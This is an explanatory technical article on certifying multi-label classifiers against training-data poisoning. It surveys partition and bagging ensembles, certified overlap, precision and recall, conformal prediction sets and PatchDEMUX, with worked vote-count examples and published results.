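# Certified label sets under data poisoning: guaranteeing how many true labels a multi-label classifier still predicts

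## Background: poisoned training data, voting ensembles and multi-label prediction

In machine learning, multi-label classification means giving each input a set of labels instead of a single one. For example, a photo library might tag one picture "beach", "dog" and "sunset". Models learn to do this from large collections of labelled examples, so anyone who can tamper with those examples can influence what the trained model predicts. The aim of a certified label set is to prove that, for a given input, at least a stated number of the correct labels stay in the predicted set, whatever the attacker did to the training data, as long as the attacker controlled no more than a stated number of examples.

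Researchers first proved guarantees against poisoning for classifiers that output a single label. Those proofs rely on counting votes, and any guarantee for a whole set of labels can start from the same counting.

### Poisoned data and certificates

Data poisoning means inserting, deleting or changing training examples to alter what the trained model predicts. Attackers have an opportunity to do this when developers gather data from many different users or from websites all over the Internet, as Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) point out in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Some attackers want the model to fail often. Others want it to fail on one input chosen in advance and behave normally on everything else, which is harder to notice.

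Many defences try to find the poisoned examples. Some discard training examples that raise the model's error rate. Others change the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that training also identifies suspicious examples. The evidence for such a defence is weak because it shows only that known attacks failed, and an attacker who knows or guesses the filter can design harmful examples that pass it. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, report that strong adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind, often break these methods. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, describe the literature as something of a "cat and mouse" game.

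A certificate is a proof, for one test input, that some property of the prediction holds under every attack within a stated budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The poisoning budget $e$ is the largest number of training examples the attacker is assumed to control. For a single-label classifier, the property is that the predicted label stays the same.

Certificates differ from input to input. The predicted label of an easy photograph may be certified against hundreds of poisoned examples, and that of a blurry one against none. A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, so even a wrong prediction can have a large certificate. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose prediction is both correct and certified at budget $e$. An older kind of guarantee bounds average accuracy, assuming that test data and clean training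 data come from similar distributions. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that it gives no assurance about any particular input.

### One poisoned example, one vote

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation is a partition ensemble. The defender splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains one base model on each, and outputs the label that gets the most votes from the base models.

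A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, decides which part each example joins. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by the number of parts and uses the remainder. The result must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples by their position in a list, one insertion at the top would shift every later example into a neighbouring part and change every base model. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise retraining could change a vote without an attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

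Now suppose label $a$ wins with $v_a$ votes and label $b$ comes second with $v_b$. An inserted or deleted example falls into one part, so it reaches one base model. The proof allows for the worst that can happen there: the model used to vote for $a$ and now votes for $b$. Label $a$ loses a vote, $b$ gains one, and the lead shrinks by two. After $e$ insertions or deletions the lead has shrunk by at most $2e$, so $a$ still wins whenever

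$$v_a - v_b > 2e.$$

If the lead is exactly $2e$, the attacker can force a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label with the smaller index, so $a$ survives a tie with any label that comes after it in the list. Taking every rival into account, the certified budget is

$$e^* = \left\lfloor \frac{v_a - \max_{b \neq a}\left(v_b + \mathbb{1}[b < a]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the indicator adds one vote to rivals that would win a tie.

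Suppose 62 of 100 base models vote "cat", 30 vote "dog" and 8 vote "horse", so cat leads dog by 32 votes. Fifteen poisoned examples can reduce the count to 47 against 45, and cat still wins. Sixteen can produce a tie at 46, and seventeen can make dog win. Ties go to the label listed first, so the certificate is 16 if "cat" precedes "dog" in the list and 15 otherwise. No ensemble can certify more than half its number of models, so even a unanimous vote of 100 gives a certificate of at most 50.

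Editing one photograph can change two base models. The edit removes the original from its part and adds the new version to the part that its new pixel sum selects, which may be a different one. Because an edit can therefore count as two changes, the certificate of 16 covers sixteen insertions or deletions but only eight edited photographs.

The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this guarantee. The theorem says that two training sets produce the same prediction if they differ by at most $e^*$ insertions and deletions, where $e^*$ is computed from the votes on one of them. So if the defender computes $e^*$ from the poisoned set and the attacker made at most $e^*$ insertions and deletions, the clean set would have produced the same prediction.

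Levine and Feizi tested the method on three standard image collections: MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (about 39,000 German traffic signs in 43 classes). The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified budget |
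|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

In the MNIST rows with 3,000 parts, each base model sees about twenty digits and is right half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time and typically withstands some 500 poisoned images. The CIFAR-10 guarantee is much weaker, because nine images out of 50,000 is a very small attack. Using more parts gives more votes and allows a larger lead, but each model learns from less data. The median shows only part of this tradeoff. When Wang and colleagues ran the same method on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 20, the ensemble with 250 parts certified 34.01% of test images and the one with 50 parts only 19.36%. At a budget of 10, the ensemble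 with 250 parts certified 44.31% and the one with 50 parts certified 46.44%.

These percentages are pessimistic in one respect, because they assume the attacker can mount a new attack, with the full budget, on every test image. Wang and colleagues give the example of two test inputs where the attacker can flip either one but not both. Neither input gets a certificate, so the certified share is 0%, although no single attack can push accuracy below 50%. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and one poisoned example, they obtained 67.85% by certifying images one at a time and 68.79% by bounding how many images one attack can spoil. The difference is less than a percentage point, but this is the smallest possible attack. The same issue arises for label sets, where the attacker's budget is shared across several labels of one input instead of several inputs.

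### Random subsamples

At about the same time, Jia, Cao and Gong reached a similar guarantee with a different method, bagging. In this old technique, each base model trains on a random subset of the training data, and the ensemble outputs the majority label. They noticed that bagging already resists poisoning if the subsets are small, because each one probably contains no poisoned example.

Suppose the training set has $n$ examples and each base model gets $s$ random draws from it, with repeats allowed. If the attacker has modified $e$ examples, a subsample contains none of them with probability $(1 - e/n)^s$. On MNIST, with 100 modified images and subsamples of 100, each draw is an unmodified image with probability 599/600, and all 100 draws are unmodified with probability about 0.85.

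The certificate uses label probabilities. The label probability of a label is the share of base models that predict it, here taken over all the subsamples one could draw. Write $p_1$ for the largest and $p_2$ for the second largest. In the worst case every base model that saw poison used to vote for the winner and now votes for the runner-up. This is the argument from the partition ensemble again, with shares in place of counts, and it shows that the winner survives $e$ modifications if

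$$p_1 - p_2 > 2\left(1 - (1 - e/n)^s\right).$$

In the MNIST example the right-hand side is about 0.31. Insertions and deletions also change the size of the training set, to some $n'$, and the full condition of Jia and colleagues takes the worst such size:

$$p_1 - p_2 > \max_{n-e \,\le\, n' \,\le\, n+e} \left[ \left(\frac{n'}{n}\right)^s - 2\left(\frac{\max(n,n') - e}{n}\right)^s + 1 \right].$$

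Both formulas leave out rounding terms of order $1/n^s$, which are negligible here. For a lead of 0.4, with the same $n$ and $s$, the formulas certify 133 modified images, 202 inserted ones or 305 deleted ones. Deletion is the mildest attack because it only makes the clean data smaller. Jia and colleagues prove that the condition is tight. For any budget above the certified one, there is some training algorithm with the same bounds on its top two label probabilities, and some poisoned training set, for which the winning label loses or ties, so a better certificate has to use more information than these two bounds.

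Computing the label probabilities exactly is infeasible because there are $n^s$ possible subsamples. Jia and colleagues instead train $N$ base models, count their votes, and use confidence intervals to get a lower bound on $p_1$ and an upper bound on $p_2$. If the lower bound does not exceed the upper bound, the method abstains. The certificate therefore holds with high probability rather than with certainty. In their experiments, they allow a 0.1% chance that at least one certificate among the 10,000 test images is wrong.

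An ensemble of 1,000 base models, each trained on a subsample of 100 images, achieved a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST when an attacker arbitrarily modifies, deletes or inserts 100 training examples. Earlier certified defences had a certified accuracy of zero under the same attack, even on the easier task of distinguishing the digits 1 and 7.

Which of the two ensembles is better depends partly on how one counts modified examples, because each counts once toward bagging's budget and twice toward the partition ensemble's. In Wang and colleagues' measurements on MNIST with 1,200 parts, the partition ensemble certifies 92.11% at a budget of 100 and 86.45% at a budget of 200. It therefore looks slightly better than bagging, at 91.1%, if the attacker only inserts 100 images, but worse if the attacker modifies 100. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report more than 46% for the partition ensemble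 with 10 poisoned examples and about 34% with 20, against less than 40% and 25% for the random methods. They grant that the random methods cover a somewhat more general attack, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Their other objection seems stronger. The random methods have a small error probability that is fixed for a finite test set, and it adds up in a service that answers queries indefinitely.

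### Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election

Wang and colleagues' later method, Finite Aggregation, also takes a vote, but it splits the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train $d$ different base models. There are $d$ times as many models, each with as much data as before, and one poisoned example affects the same fraction of them. The guarantee is stronger because it takes into account how those $d$ models actually voted. Poisoning a model that already votes for the runner-up doesn't reduce the winner's lead. If 20 of 32 affected models vote for the winner, 10 for the runner-up and 2 for something else, poisoning all of them reduces the winner's lead about a third less than the worst case assumed for the partition ensemble. With $d = 32$, the certified share of test images rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. Accuracy on clean data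 stayed about the same, but 32 times as many models had to be trained.

Run-Off Election, from Rezaei and colleagues, adds a second round of voting between the top two labels, in which every base model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the example with 62 votes for cat and 30 for dog, the 8 models that voted "horse" now choose between cat and dog, a preference that a plain majority vote ignores. The second round usually widens the lead. It improved Finite Aggregation by up to 4.79 points on MNIST, 4.73 on CIFAR-10 and 3.54 on GTSRB. Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of about 27 points over Finite Aggregation on CIFAR-10 when each base model is an average of several models trained on the same part. Most of that gain comes from the better base models, since the second round accounts for at most 3.70 points of it.

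One step in the proof for two rounds also matters for sets of labels. To eliminate the winner in the first round, an attacker must lift two rivals above it at once. Suppose the winner has 50 votes and two rivals have 20 each. Moving 15 votes from the winner to one rival ties them at 35, but tying all three at 30 takes 20 moved votes. A bound computed for each rival separately would be only 15.

These results date from 2020 to 2023, and newer ones build on them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) still calls partition ensembles the state of the art against general poisoning. For attackers who alter only labels, it improves the ensembles' guarantees by calculating how many bad examples it takes to change a base model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. On CIFAR-10, this raised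 the median number of altered labels certified against by up to 26.5%, with the training data split into 10 parts instead of 1,000.

### Several labels at once

In multi-label classification, each input has a set of true labels. These labels often occur together. Most pictures of a beach also show the sea, for example, so a classifier can learn that one label makes the other more likely. Each training example has a whole set of labels, so an attacker who controls one example can influence the classifier's predictions for several labels at once.

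A multi-label model usually computes a score for every label and then converts the scores into a set. One way is to output the $k$ labels with the highest scores, for a fixed $k$. This is simple, but with $k = 3$ a picture with one true label gets at least two wrong ones, and a picture with five true labels loses at least two. The other way is to output every label whose score exceeds its own threshold, so the size of the set varies and the set can be empty. To remove a true label from the set, an attacker must get another label to take its place if $k$ is fixed, but not if the model uses thresholds.

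The single-label certificate works poorly for either kind of output. Suppose 100 base models each vote for several labels, and "beach" gets 95 votes, "sea" 93 and "dog" 40. "Beach" leads "sea" by only 2 votes, which certifies the prediction against at most one poisoned example. But if both are true labels and the ensemble outputs two labels, "sea" can overtake "beach" without doing any harm. The relevant lead is that of "sea" over "dog", which is 53 votes.

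The closest published certificates are PORE and MultiGuard. PORE covers the sets of items that a recommender system suggests when its training data are poisoned. MultiGuard covers label sets, but for an attacker who perturbs the input and leaves the training data alone. No published certificate appears to cover multi-label classifiers in general when the training data are poisoned.

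## What can be guaranteed about a set of labels

A certificate for a single-label classifier proves that the predicted label stays the same. For a multi-label classifier, proving that the whole predicted set stays the same is a poor target, because any change to the set makes the certificate fail. Suppose a model gives a photograph five correct labels, and an attacker within the budget can remove any one of them but never two. Four correct labels always survive, yet the certificate fails just as it would if the attacker could remove all five. It also fails if the attacker can only replace one wrong label with another.

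Large sets make this worse, because the certificate depends on the smallest vote gap between a label inside the set and a label outside it. In a five-label set, if the fifth label has only one more vote than the sixth, a single poisoned example can swap them, however many votes the first four have.

Requiring a prediction set to contain every true label makes it larger, even without an attacker. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives an example from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of objects. A method that had to capture every true label of an image with a stated probability returned larger sets than one that only limited the share of true labels it missed.

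### Four possible guarantees

Suppose a street photograph has the true labels "car", "bicycle" and "traffic light", and a classifier always outputs five labels. After training on clean data, it outputs those three plus two wrong ones, "bus" and "bench". Suppose also that an attacker within the budget can only leave this output unchanged or turn it into one of the following.

| Output after the attack | Labels shared with the clean output | True labels |
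|---|---|---|
| car, bicycle, traffic light, bus, truck | 4 | 3 |
| car, bicycle, bus, bench, truck | 4 | 2 |
| car, traffic light, bus, bench, truck | 4 | 2 |
| bicycle, traffic light, bus, bench, truck | 4 | 2 |

A certificate for an identical set fails here, since the attacker can change the output.

One could instead certify each label that stays in the set under every attack. The only such label is "bus", which is not a true label. Each true label is missing from one of the outputs, so none of them gets a certificate, even though no attack removes more than one true label.

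Counting the overlap with the clean prediction gives a better guarantee, that at least four of the five original labels remain. But this count gives losing "bench" the same weight as losing "bicycle". Counting the overlap with the true labels removes that problem, and the guarantee becomes that at least two of the three true labels remain.

The overlap with the true labels seems the most useful summary of how good the output still is, but it doesn't identify which labels remain. If a classifier reads chest X-rays, a guarantee that it still predicts two of three findings doesn't rule out that the missing one is the tumour. Someone who cares about one particular label needs a certificate for that label.

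### Certified overlap, precision, recall and F1

Both Jia, Qu and Gong (2022), in *MultiGuard*, and Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, certify the overlap with a chosen set, and they call the resulting number the certified intersection size. For poisoned training data and true labels, the certified overlap $r$ is

$$r = \min_{D' \in \mathcal{B}(D,e)} \left| L \cap F(D') \right|.$$

Here $L$ is the set of true labels of the input, and $D$ is the clean training set. The set $\mathcal{B}(D,e)$ contains every training set an attacker with budget $e$ can make from $D$, including $D$ itself. The set $F(D')$ contains the $k$ labels the ensemble outputs after training on $D'$. In the street example, $r = 2$.

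A defender cannot compute this minimum directly, because the attacker can put anything in the poisoned examples and the defender would have to retrain the ensemble for every possibility. In practice, a method computes a proven lower bound on the minimum. An input with a proven overlap of two may therefore keep three true labels even under the worst attack.

A single-label certificate is one number, the largest budget that the prediction withstands, while a certificate for a set gives a value of $r$ for each budget $e$, and $r$ never increases as $e$ grows. For example, an image might keep three true labels up to a budget of 4, two up to 11 and one up to 30. If each input has one true label and the ensemble outputs one label, $r$ is 1 or 0, and its average over the test inputs is the certified accuracy of the previous section.

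The overlap needs some scale, since keeping two labels out of two is better than keeping two out of ten. Both papers use three standard measures. Precision is the share of output labels that are true, recall is the share of true labels that are in the output, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With $d$ true labels and $k$ output labels, the certified versions are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{r}{d}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{r}{k} \cdot \frac{r}{d}}{\frac{r}{k} + \frac{r}{d}} = \frac{2r}{d+k}.$$

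The street example has $d = 3$, $k = 5$ and $r = 2$, so the certified precision is 0.40, the certified recall is 0.67 and the certified F1 is 0.50. Because $d$ and $k$ are fixed, the attack that lowers one measure the most also lowers the other two the most. This would not hold for a classifier that outputs every label that scores above a threshold, because attacks could also change the number of labels in the set.

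Certified precision needs some care. The output cannot contain more than $\min(d,k)$ true labels, so precision cannot exceed $\min(d,k)/k$, even for a perfect classifier that nobody attacks. A small $k$ limits recall in the same way. For an input with three true labels, the highest possible values are:

| Labels in the output ($k$) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
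| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The certified precision of 0.40 in the street example is therefore 0.40 out of a possible 0.60. When Jia and colleagues test MultiGuard on MS COCO, they output ten labels per image by default, but an image has only 2.9 true labels on average, so the average precision can't be much above 29%. On VOC 2007, which has about 10,000 photographs with an average of 2.5 labels each, they output three labels, and the limit is about 83%. Comparing certified precision between these two collections would mostly reflect the difference in $k$.

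Recall alone can mislead. A classifier that always outputs every possible label is useless, but it has a certified recall of 100% against any attack.

### The ranking condition

The proofs for MultiGuard and PORE both start from a fact about rankings. The ensemble outputs the $k$ labels with the highest label probabilities, or equivalently the most votes. If an attack leaves fewer than $r$ true labels in the output, then the output contains at least $k-r+1$ other labels, and at least one of the $r$ strongest true labels is missing. Every label in the output is at least as strong as every label outside it, so each of those $k-r+1$ other labels is at least as strong as the missing true label.

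Now sort the labels by their probabilities after the attack. Write $t_1 \ge t_2 \ge \dots \ge t_d$ for the true labels and $o_1 \ge o_2 \ge \dots$ for the other labels. The missing true label has a probability of at least $t_r$, because it is among the $r$ strongest. The weakest of the $k-r+1$ other labels has a probability of at most $o_{k-r+1}$. An overlap below $r$ therefore implies $t_r \le o_{k-r+1}$. It follows that if

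$$t_r > o_{k-r+1}$$

after every attack within the budget, then at least $r$ true labels always remain in the output.

Suppose that after some attack the three true labels have 80, 60 and 30 votes, the four strongest other labels have 55, 50, 45 and 40, and the ensemble outputs the five labels with the most votes. An overlap of at least two requires the second-strongest true label to have more votes than the fourth-strongest other label, which it does, since 60 is more than 40. An overlap of three requires the third-strongest true label to have more votes than the third-strongest other label, which it does not, since 30 is less than 45. The output therefore contains two true labels and three others.

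In the earlier example with "beach", "sea" and "dog", the condition for keeping both true labels depends on the 53-vote lead of "sea" over "dog".

A larger $r$ makes the condition harder to meet, because $t_r$ falls and $o_{k-r+1}$ rises. Both papers therefore use binary search to find the largest provable $r$.

Apart from ties, the ranking condition fails exactly when the overlap is below $r$. If $t_r < o_{k-r+1}$, then at least $k-r+1$ other labels rank above the $r$-th true label, which leaves room for at most $r-1$ true labels in the top $k$. Nobody can check the condition for every attack, so a proof has to replace $t_r$ with a lower bound and $o_{k-r+1}$ with an upper bound. Any looseness in those bounds makes the certified overlap smaller than it could be.

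### Guarantees without the true labels

The definition of certified overlap contains $L$, the set of true labels. Researchers know this set when they evaluate a classifier on labelled test images, but not when the classifier is deployed on new, unlabelled images.

Single-label certificates cover only stability because, as *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) notes, a learner usually cannot be fully confident that its prediction is correct.

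Correctness can be guaranteed, but only with assumptions about the data. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan and Blum, 2022) gives single-label predictions that are certain to be correct as long as the attacker stays within the budget, even if the attacker knows the test example in advance. Its basic setting assumes that some classifier of a known type makes no mistakes on the clean data, although the paper also extends the results to cases without a perfect classifier. It's hard to see how a defender would verify such an assumption for, say, neural networks that classify photographs.

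What a deployed multi-label system can certify is the overlap with its own clean prediction. The definition in PORE covers this case, because the set in it may be either the items that the system recommends without an attack or the items that the user really wants. The two overlaps are related by a small calculation that isn't from the PORE or MultiGuard papers. Suppose the clean output contains $h$ true labels, and at least $q$ of its $k$ labels survive every attack. The attacker can then remove at most $k-q$ labels, so at least

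$$h - (k - q)$$

true labels remain. In the street example, this is $3 - (5 - 4) = 2$, which happens to be the exact answer. Often the bound is much weaker. If a system outputs ten labels, three of them correct, then a guarantee that seven of the ten survive is compatible with losing all three correct ones. A high overlap with the clean prediction says little about the true labels when $k$ is much larger than $d$.

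PORE also needs a clean matrix of user ratings, because its proof starts with clean data and adds fake users. A defender whose data already contain fake users would need a proof that also covers removing them, as the proof for partition ensembles does.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction also produces sets with a guarantee, and researchers have already certified these sets against poisoning. Each set, however, lists candidates for the input's one true class.

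The usual method trains a classifier and defines a score for how well a class fits an input. It then scores the true classes of separate labelled examples, the calibration data, and picks a threshold that about 90% of those scores reach. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score reaches the threshold. If the calibration and test examples come from the same distribution, the set contains the true class with a probability of at least 90%, or whatever level the user chose. This probability is an average over inputs, so the sets for difficult inputs may miss the true class much more than 10% of the time.

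An attacker can poison the training data to spoil the scores, or the calibration data to shift the threshold, and either attack may make the sets empty or very large. Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, defend against both by partitioning the data. They split the training data with the same pixel-sum rule as Levine and Feizi, train one classifier on each part, and base each class's score on its share of the votes. They also split the calibration data, so that each part gives its own threshold and therefore its own set. The final set contains the classes that appear in enough of these sets.

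The required number of sets comes from a binomial distribution. With 22 parts and a 90% target, each set contains the true class with a probability of at least 0.9. If the sets were independent, the true class would appear in 17 or fewer of them at most 6% of the time, and in 18 or fewer up to 17% of the time. Requiring at least 18 sets would therefore keep the miss rate below 10%. Independence looks doubtful, because all 22 sets concern the same test image, and a difficult image can affect all of them at once. The measured coverage of 90.2%, meaning the share of test images whose set contains the true class, is therefore better evidence than the proof.

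Scholten and Günnemann call a set coverage reliable if no attack within the budget can remove a class from it, and size reliable if no such attack can add one. A set with both properties cannot change under these attacks. One poisoned calibration example changes at most one of the 22 sets, so a class that appears in all of them stays in the final set after four poisoned examples but may drop out after five. A class that appears in none of them can enter the final set only if at least 18 sets change, so the method protects better against additions than against removals.

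The experiment used CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images for calibration and 9,000 for testing. The last column gives the share of test images whose label set provably loses no class.

| Poisoned data | Parts | Coverage on clean data | Average set size | Coverage-reliable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 calibration | 90.2% | 0.94 | over 93% with 4 poisoned examples |
| Training | 100 training | 90.7% | 3.18 | over 34% with 4 poisoned examples |
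| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | over 31% with 3 poisoned examples of each kind |

With 15 poisoned calibration examples, over 87% of the sets were still size reliable. The 93% figure for coverage is slightly inflated by empty sets, which count as coverage reliable because they contain no classes that could be removed. The average set size was 0.94, so at least 6% of the sets were empty.

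Poisoned training data are much harder to handle. A poisoned training example affects only one of the 100 classifiers, but that classifier votes on the test image and on every calibration image, so the attack can change both the score and the threshold. Splitting the training data also makes each classifier less accurate, which enlarges the sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, splitting the data into ten parts reduced each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average set contained more than 42 classes. With 100 parts, starting from classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, reduced the average set size from about 43 to about 18, but the guarantee then covers only the data used for fine-tuning. A newer method called EnCP also partitions the data and takes a vote, according to *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*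 (2026).

These certificates are all-or-nothing, like the identical-set guarantee for multi-label outputs. This makes more sense when there is only one true class, because any class the attacker removes might be the true one. The 90% probability applies to clean data. Under poisoning, Scholten and Günnemann certify only that individual sets don't shrink or grow.

Conformal methods can also handle several true labels per input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a version that chooses the threshold so that the sets contain, on average, 90% of the true labels. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) tested this on MS COCO with 4,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the sets missed an average of 9.96% of the true labels, just under the permitted 10%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses the same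 task and 10% target.

This guarantee on average recall is the closest conformal counterpart to certified recall, but the two differ greatly. A classifier with an average recall of 90% can still miss every true label of some images, and the conformal guarantee relies on the calibration data being unpoisoned. Certified recall applies to an individual image, under the worst attack within the budget.

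Poisoned calibration data can make the clean average impossible to determine. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) gives an example in which half of the calibration scores are 1, the other half are 0, and a fifth of the data is contaminated. If every contaminated score is 1, then 37.5% of the clean scores are 1, but if every contaminated score is 0, then 62.5% are. Both cases produce the same calibration scores, so a numerical guarantee about clean coverage requires either separate clean, labelled data or further assumptions about how the data arise.

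## Certifying each label separately

The easiest way to certify an overlap is to apply a single-label certificate to each true label separately and count the labels that pass. If two of an image's three true labels pass at budget $e$, both remain in the output under every attack within that budget, so the certified overlap is at least two.

How to certify a single label depends on how the classifier chooses its output. If it outputs every label that scores above a threshold, each label is a separate yes/no decision. If it outputs the $k$ highest-ranked labels, the certificate must guarantee that a given true label stays among them.

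A small example, not taken from any of the papers, illustrates both cases. A defender splits the training data into 100 parts and trains one base model on each. Each base model votes for $k'$ labels, with $k' = 1$ here. For one test image, the true labels $a$ and $b$ get 50 and 30 votes, and the other labels $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ get 8, 6, 4 and 2. As in Levine and Feizi's partition ensemble, inserting or deleting one training example can change one base model's vote.

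### A yes/no question for each label

If the ensemble decides yes or no for each label separately, whether it outputs a label depends only on that label's votes. Under a majority rule, the single-label certificate applies directly, with "yes" and "no" as the two classes. But in the example, a majority rule would output nothing, because each model names only one label and no label gets more than half the votes. Suppose instead that the ensemble outputs every label with at least 20 votes. On clean data, it then outputs exactly $a$ and $b$.

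An attack with budget $e$ can change a label's vote count by at most $e$. If the classifier outputs every label with at least $m$ votes, a label with $v$ votes therefore stays in the output if $v - e \ge m$ and stays out if $v + e < m$.

The yes/no version must also certify that absent labels stay absent, because an attacker can lower precision by adding wrong labels without removing any correct ones.

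| Label | Votes | Correct answer | Certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 50 | present | 30 |
| $b$ | 30 | present | 10 |
| $w$ | 8 | absent | 11 |
| $x$ | 6 | absent | 13 |
| $y$ | 4 | absent | 15 |
| $z$ | 2 | absent | 17 |

At any given budget, a true label that passes is a guaranteed true positive. A true label that fails might be missing after an attack, so it counts as a false negative, and an absent label that fails counts as a false positive. These counts give a lower bound $TP_{\min}$ on true positives and upper bounds $FN_{\max}$ and $FP_{\max}$ on the two kinds of error, and hence

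$$\text{precision} \ge \frac{TP_{\min}}{TP_{\min} + FP_{\max}}, \qquad \text{recall} \ge \frac{TP_{\min}}{TP_{\min} + FN_{\max}}.$$

Recall's denominator is the number of true labels, and $TP_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the certified overlap. At a budget of 14, $a$, $y$ and $z$ pass, while $b$, $w$ and $x$ fail. The ensemble therefore has at least one true positive, at most one false negative and at most two false positives. This gives a certified recall of 1/2 and a certified precision of 1/3.

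Absent labels can greatly lower certified precision because there are so many. An average MS COCO image has 2.9 true labels and about 77 absent ones. Even if every true label and 99% of the absent ones pass certification, the remaining 1% adds about 0.77 possible false positives per image, which limits certified precision to about 79%.

A defender can split a problem into yes/no questions and still certify them together. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for single-label classification when the attacker changes training labels. They train one yes/no classifier per class and output the class with the highest score. Changing an example's label from "cat" to "dog" alters the training data of both the cat and the dog classifier, but their certificate counts it as only one change. However, with $n$ training examples and $K$ classes, the exact calculation has $n \times K$ yes/no variables, and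 its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### PatchDEMUX

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) is the clearest use of the yes/no version, though it defends against patch attacks rather than data poisoning. The attacker leaves the training data alone and changes only one small region of the test image. The patch could be a printed sticker in front of the camera. PatchDEMUX takes any single-label certificate against patches and applies it to each label's yes/no question.

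For their experiments, Jacob and colleagues used an existing certificate called PatchCleanser, which hides parts of the image behind masks. The masks are large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. For each label, the classifier answers the yes/no question once per mask. If all the answers agree, that answer is the output. If they don't, each mask that gave the minority answer gets a second round, in which the classifier runs on the image with that mask and each of the masks in turn. If the minority answer stays the same throughout any of these second rounds, it is the output. Otherwise, the output is the majority answer.

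A label is certified if the classifier predicts it correctly on the clean image under every pair of masks. This is enough because one mask hides the patch completely, and under that mask the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask. If a wrong answer is in the minority, the second round rejects it, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct answer. If the correct answer is in the minority, the second round accepts it, because the mask that hides the patch gives the correct answer in combination with every second mask.

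Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX on about 41,000 validation images from MS COCO and about 5,000 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has only 20 classes. They used 36 masks and assumed the patch covers at most 2% of the image. They varied the score threshold to measure precision at different levels of recall. Average precision summarises these measurements in one number, here for recall of 25% and above. The last row of the table relies on there being only one patch.

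| Setting | COCO: average precision | COCO: precision at 50% recall | VOC: average precision | VOC: precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no attack | 91.1% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| PatchDEMUX, no attack | 85.3% | 99.2% | 92.6% | 99.9% |
| Certified, each label separately | 41.8% | 51.0% | 54.9% | 74.7% |
| Certified, one patch location | 44.9% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 75.7% |

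The defence lowers average precision on clean COCO images by about six points, but certified average precision is more than 40 points below that defended score. At 75% certified recall, certified precision is only 22.7%. This is partly because many objects in COCO are small, so two masks can hide the object itself and make its label fail certification. Training the classifier on partly masked images raised certified average precision on COCO by six to seven points. Without that training, and using the single location, increasing the patch size from 0.5% to 8% of the image lowered certified average precision on COCO from 51.2% to 19.7%.

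Jacob and colleagues consider tests with actual attacks unnecessary because the bounds hold for any patch. This is fair for the guarantee itself, but the bounds alone don't show how much of the 40-point gap comes from patches that would really work and how much from the bounds being loose.

Before PatchDEMUX, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal tried the idea with PatchCleanser alone in *WIP*, a 2024 work-in-progress paper, and called the method Multi-Label PatchCleanser. With an older classifier and a fixed threshold of 0.8, they obtained 47.36% certified precision and 38.55% certified recall on COCO. On clean images, the defence raised precision from 88.07% to 92.67% but lowered recall from 79.23% to 61.75%. The masks apparently made the classifier miss more objects but raise fewer false alarms.

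The guarantee also varied widely between labels. On a scale where a perfect classifier gets 1, the certified precision-recall curve scored 0.858 for "person" and 0.013 for "toaster". The undefended classifier also struggled with toasters, scoring 0.333, but almost none of that performance could be certified.

### One patch has one location

Suppose a picture shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three labels can be certified on its own. Certifying each label separately gives a certified recall of zero, because all three could be lost. But suppose the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable only to a patch in the bottom left corner, and the people only to one near the top. A single patch can't be in both places, so at least one label survives and the certified recall is 1/3.

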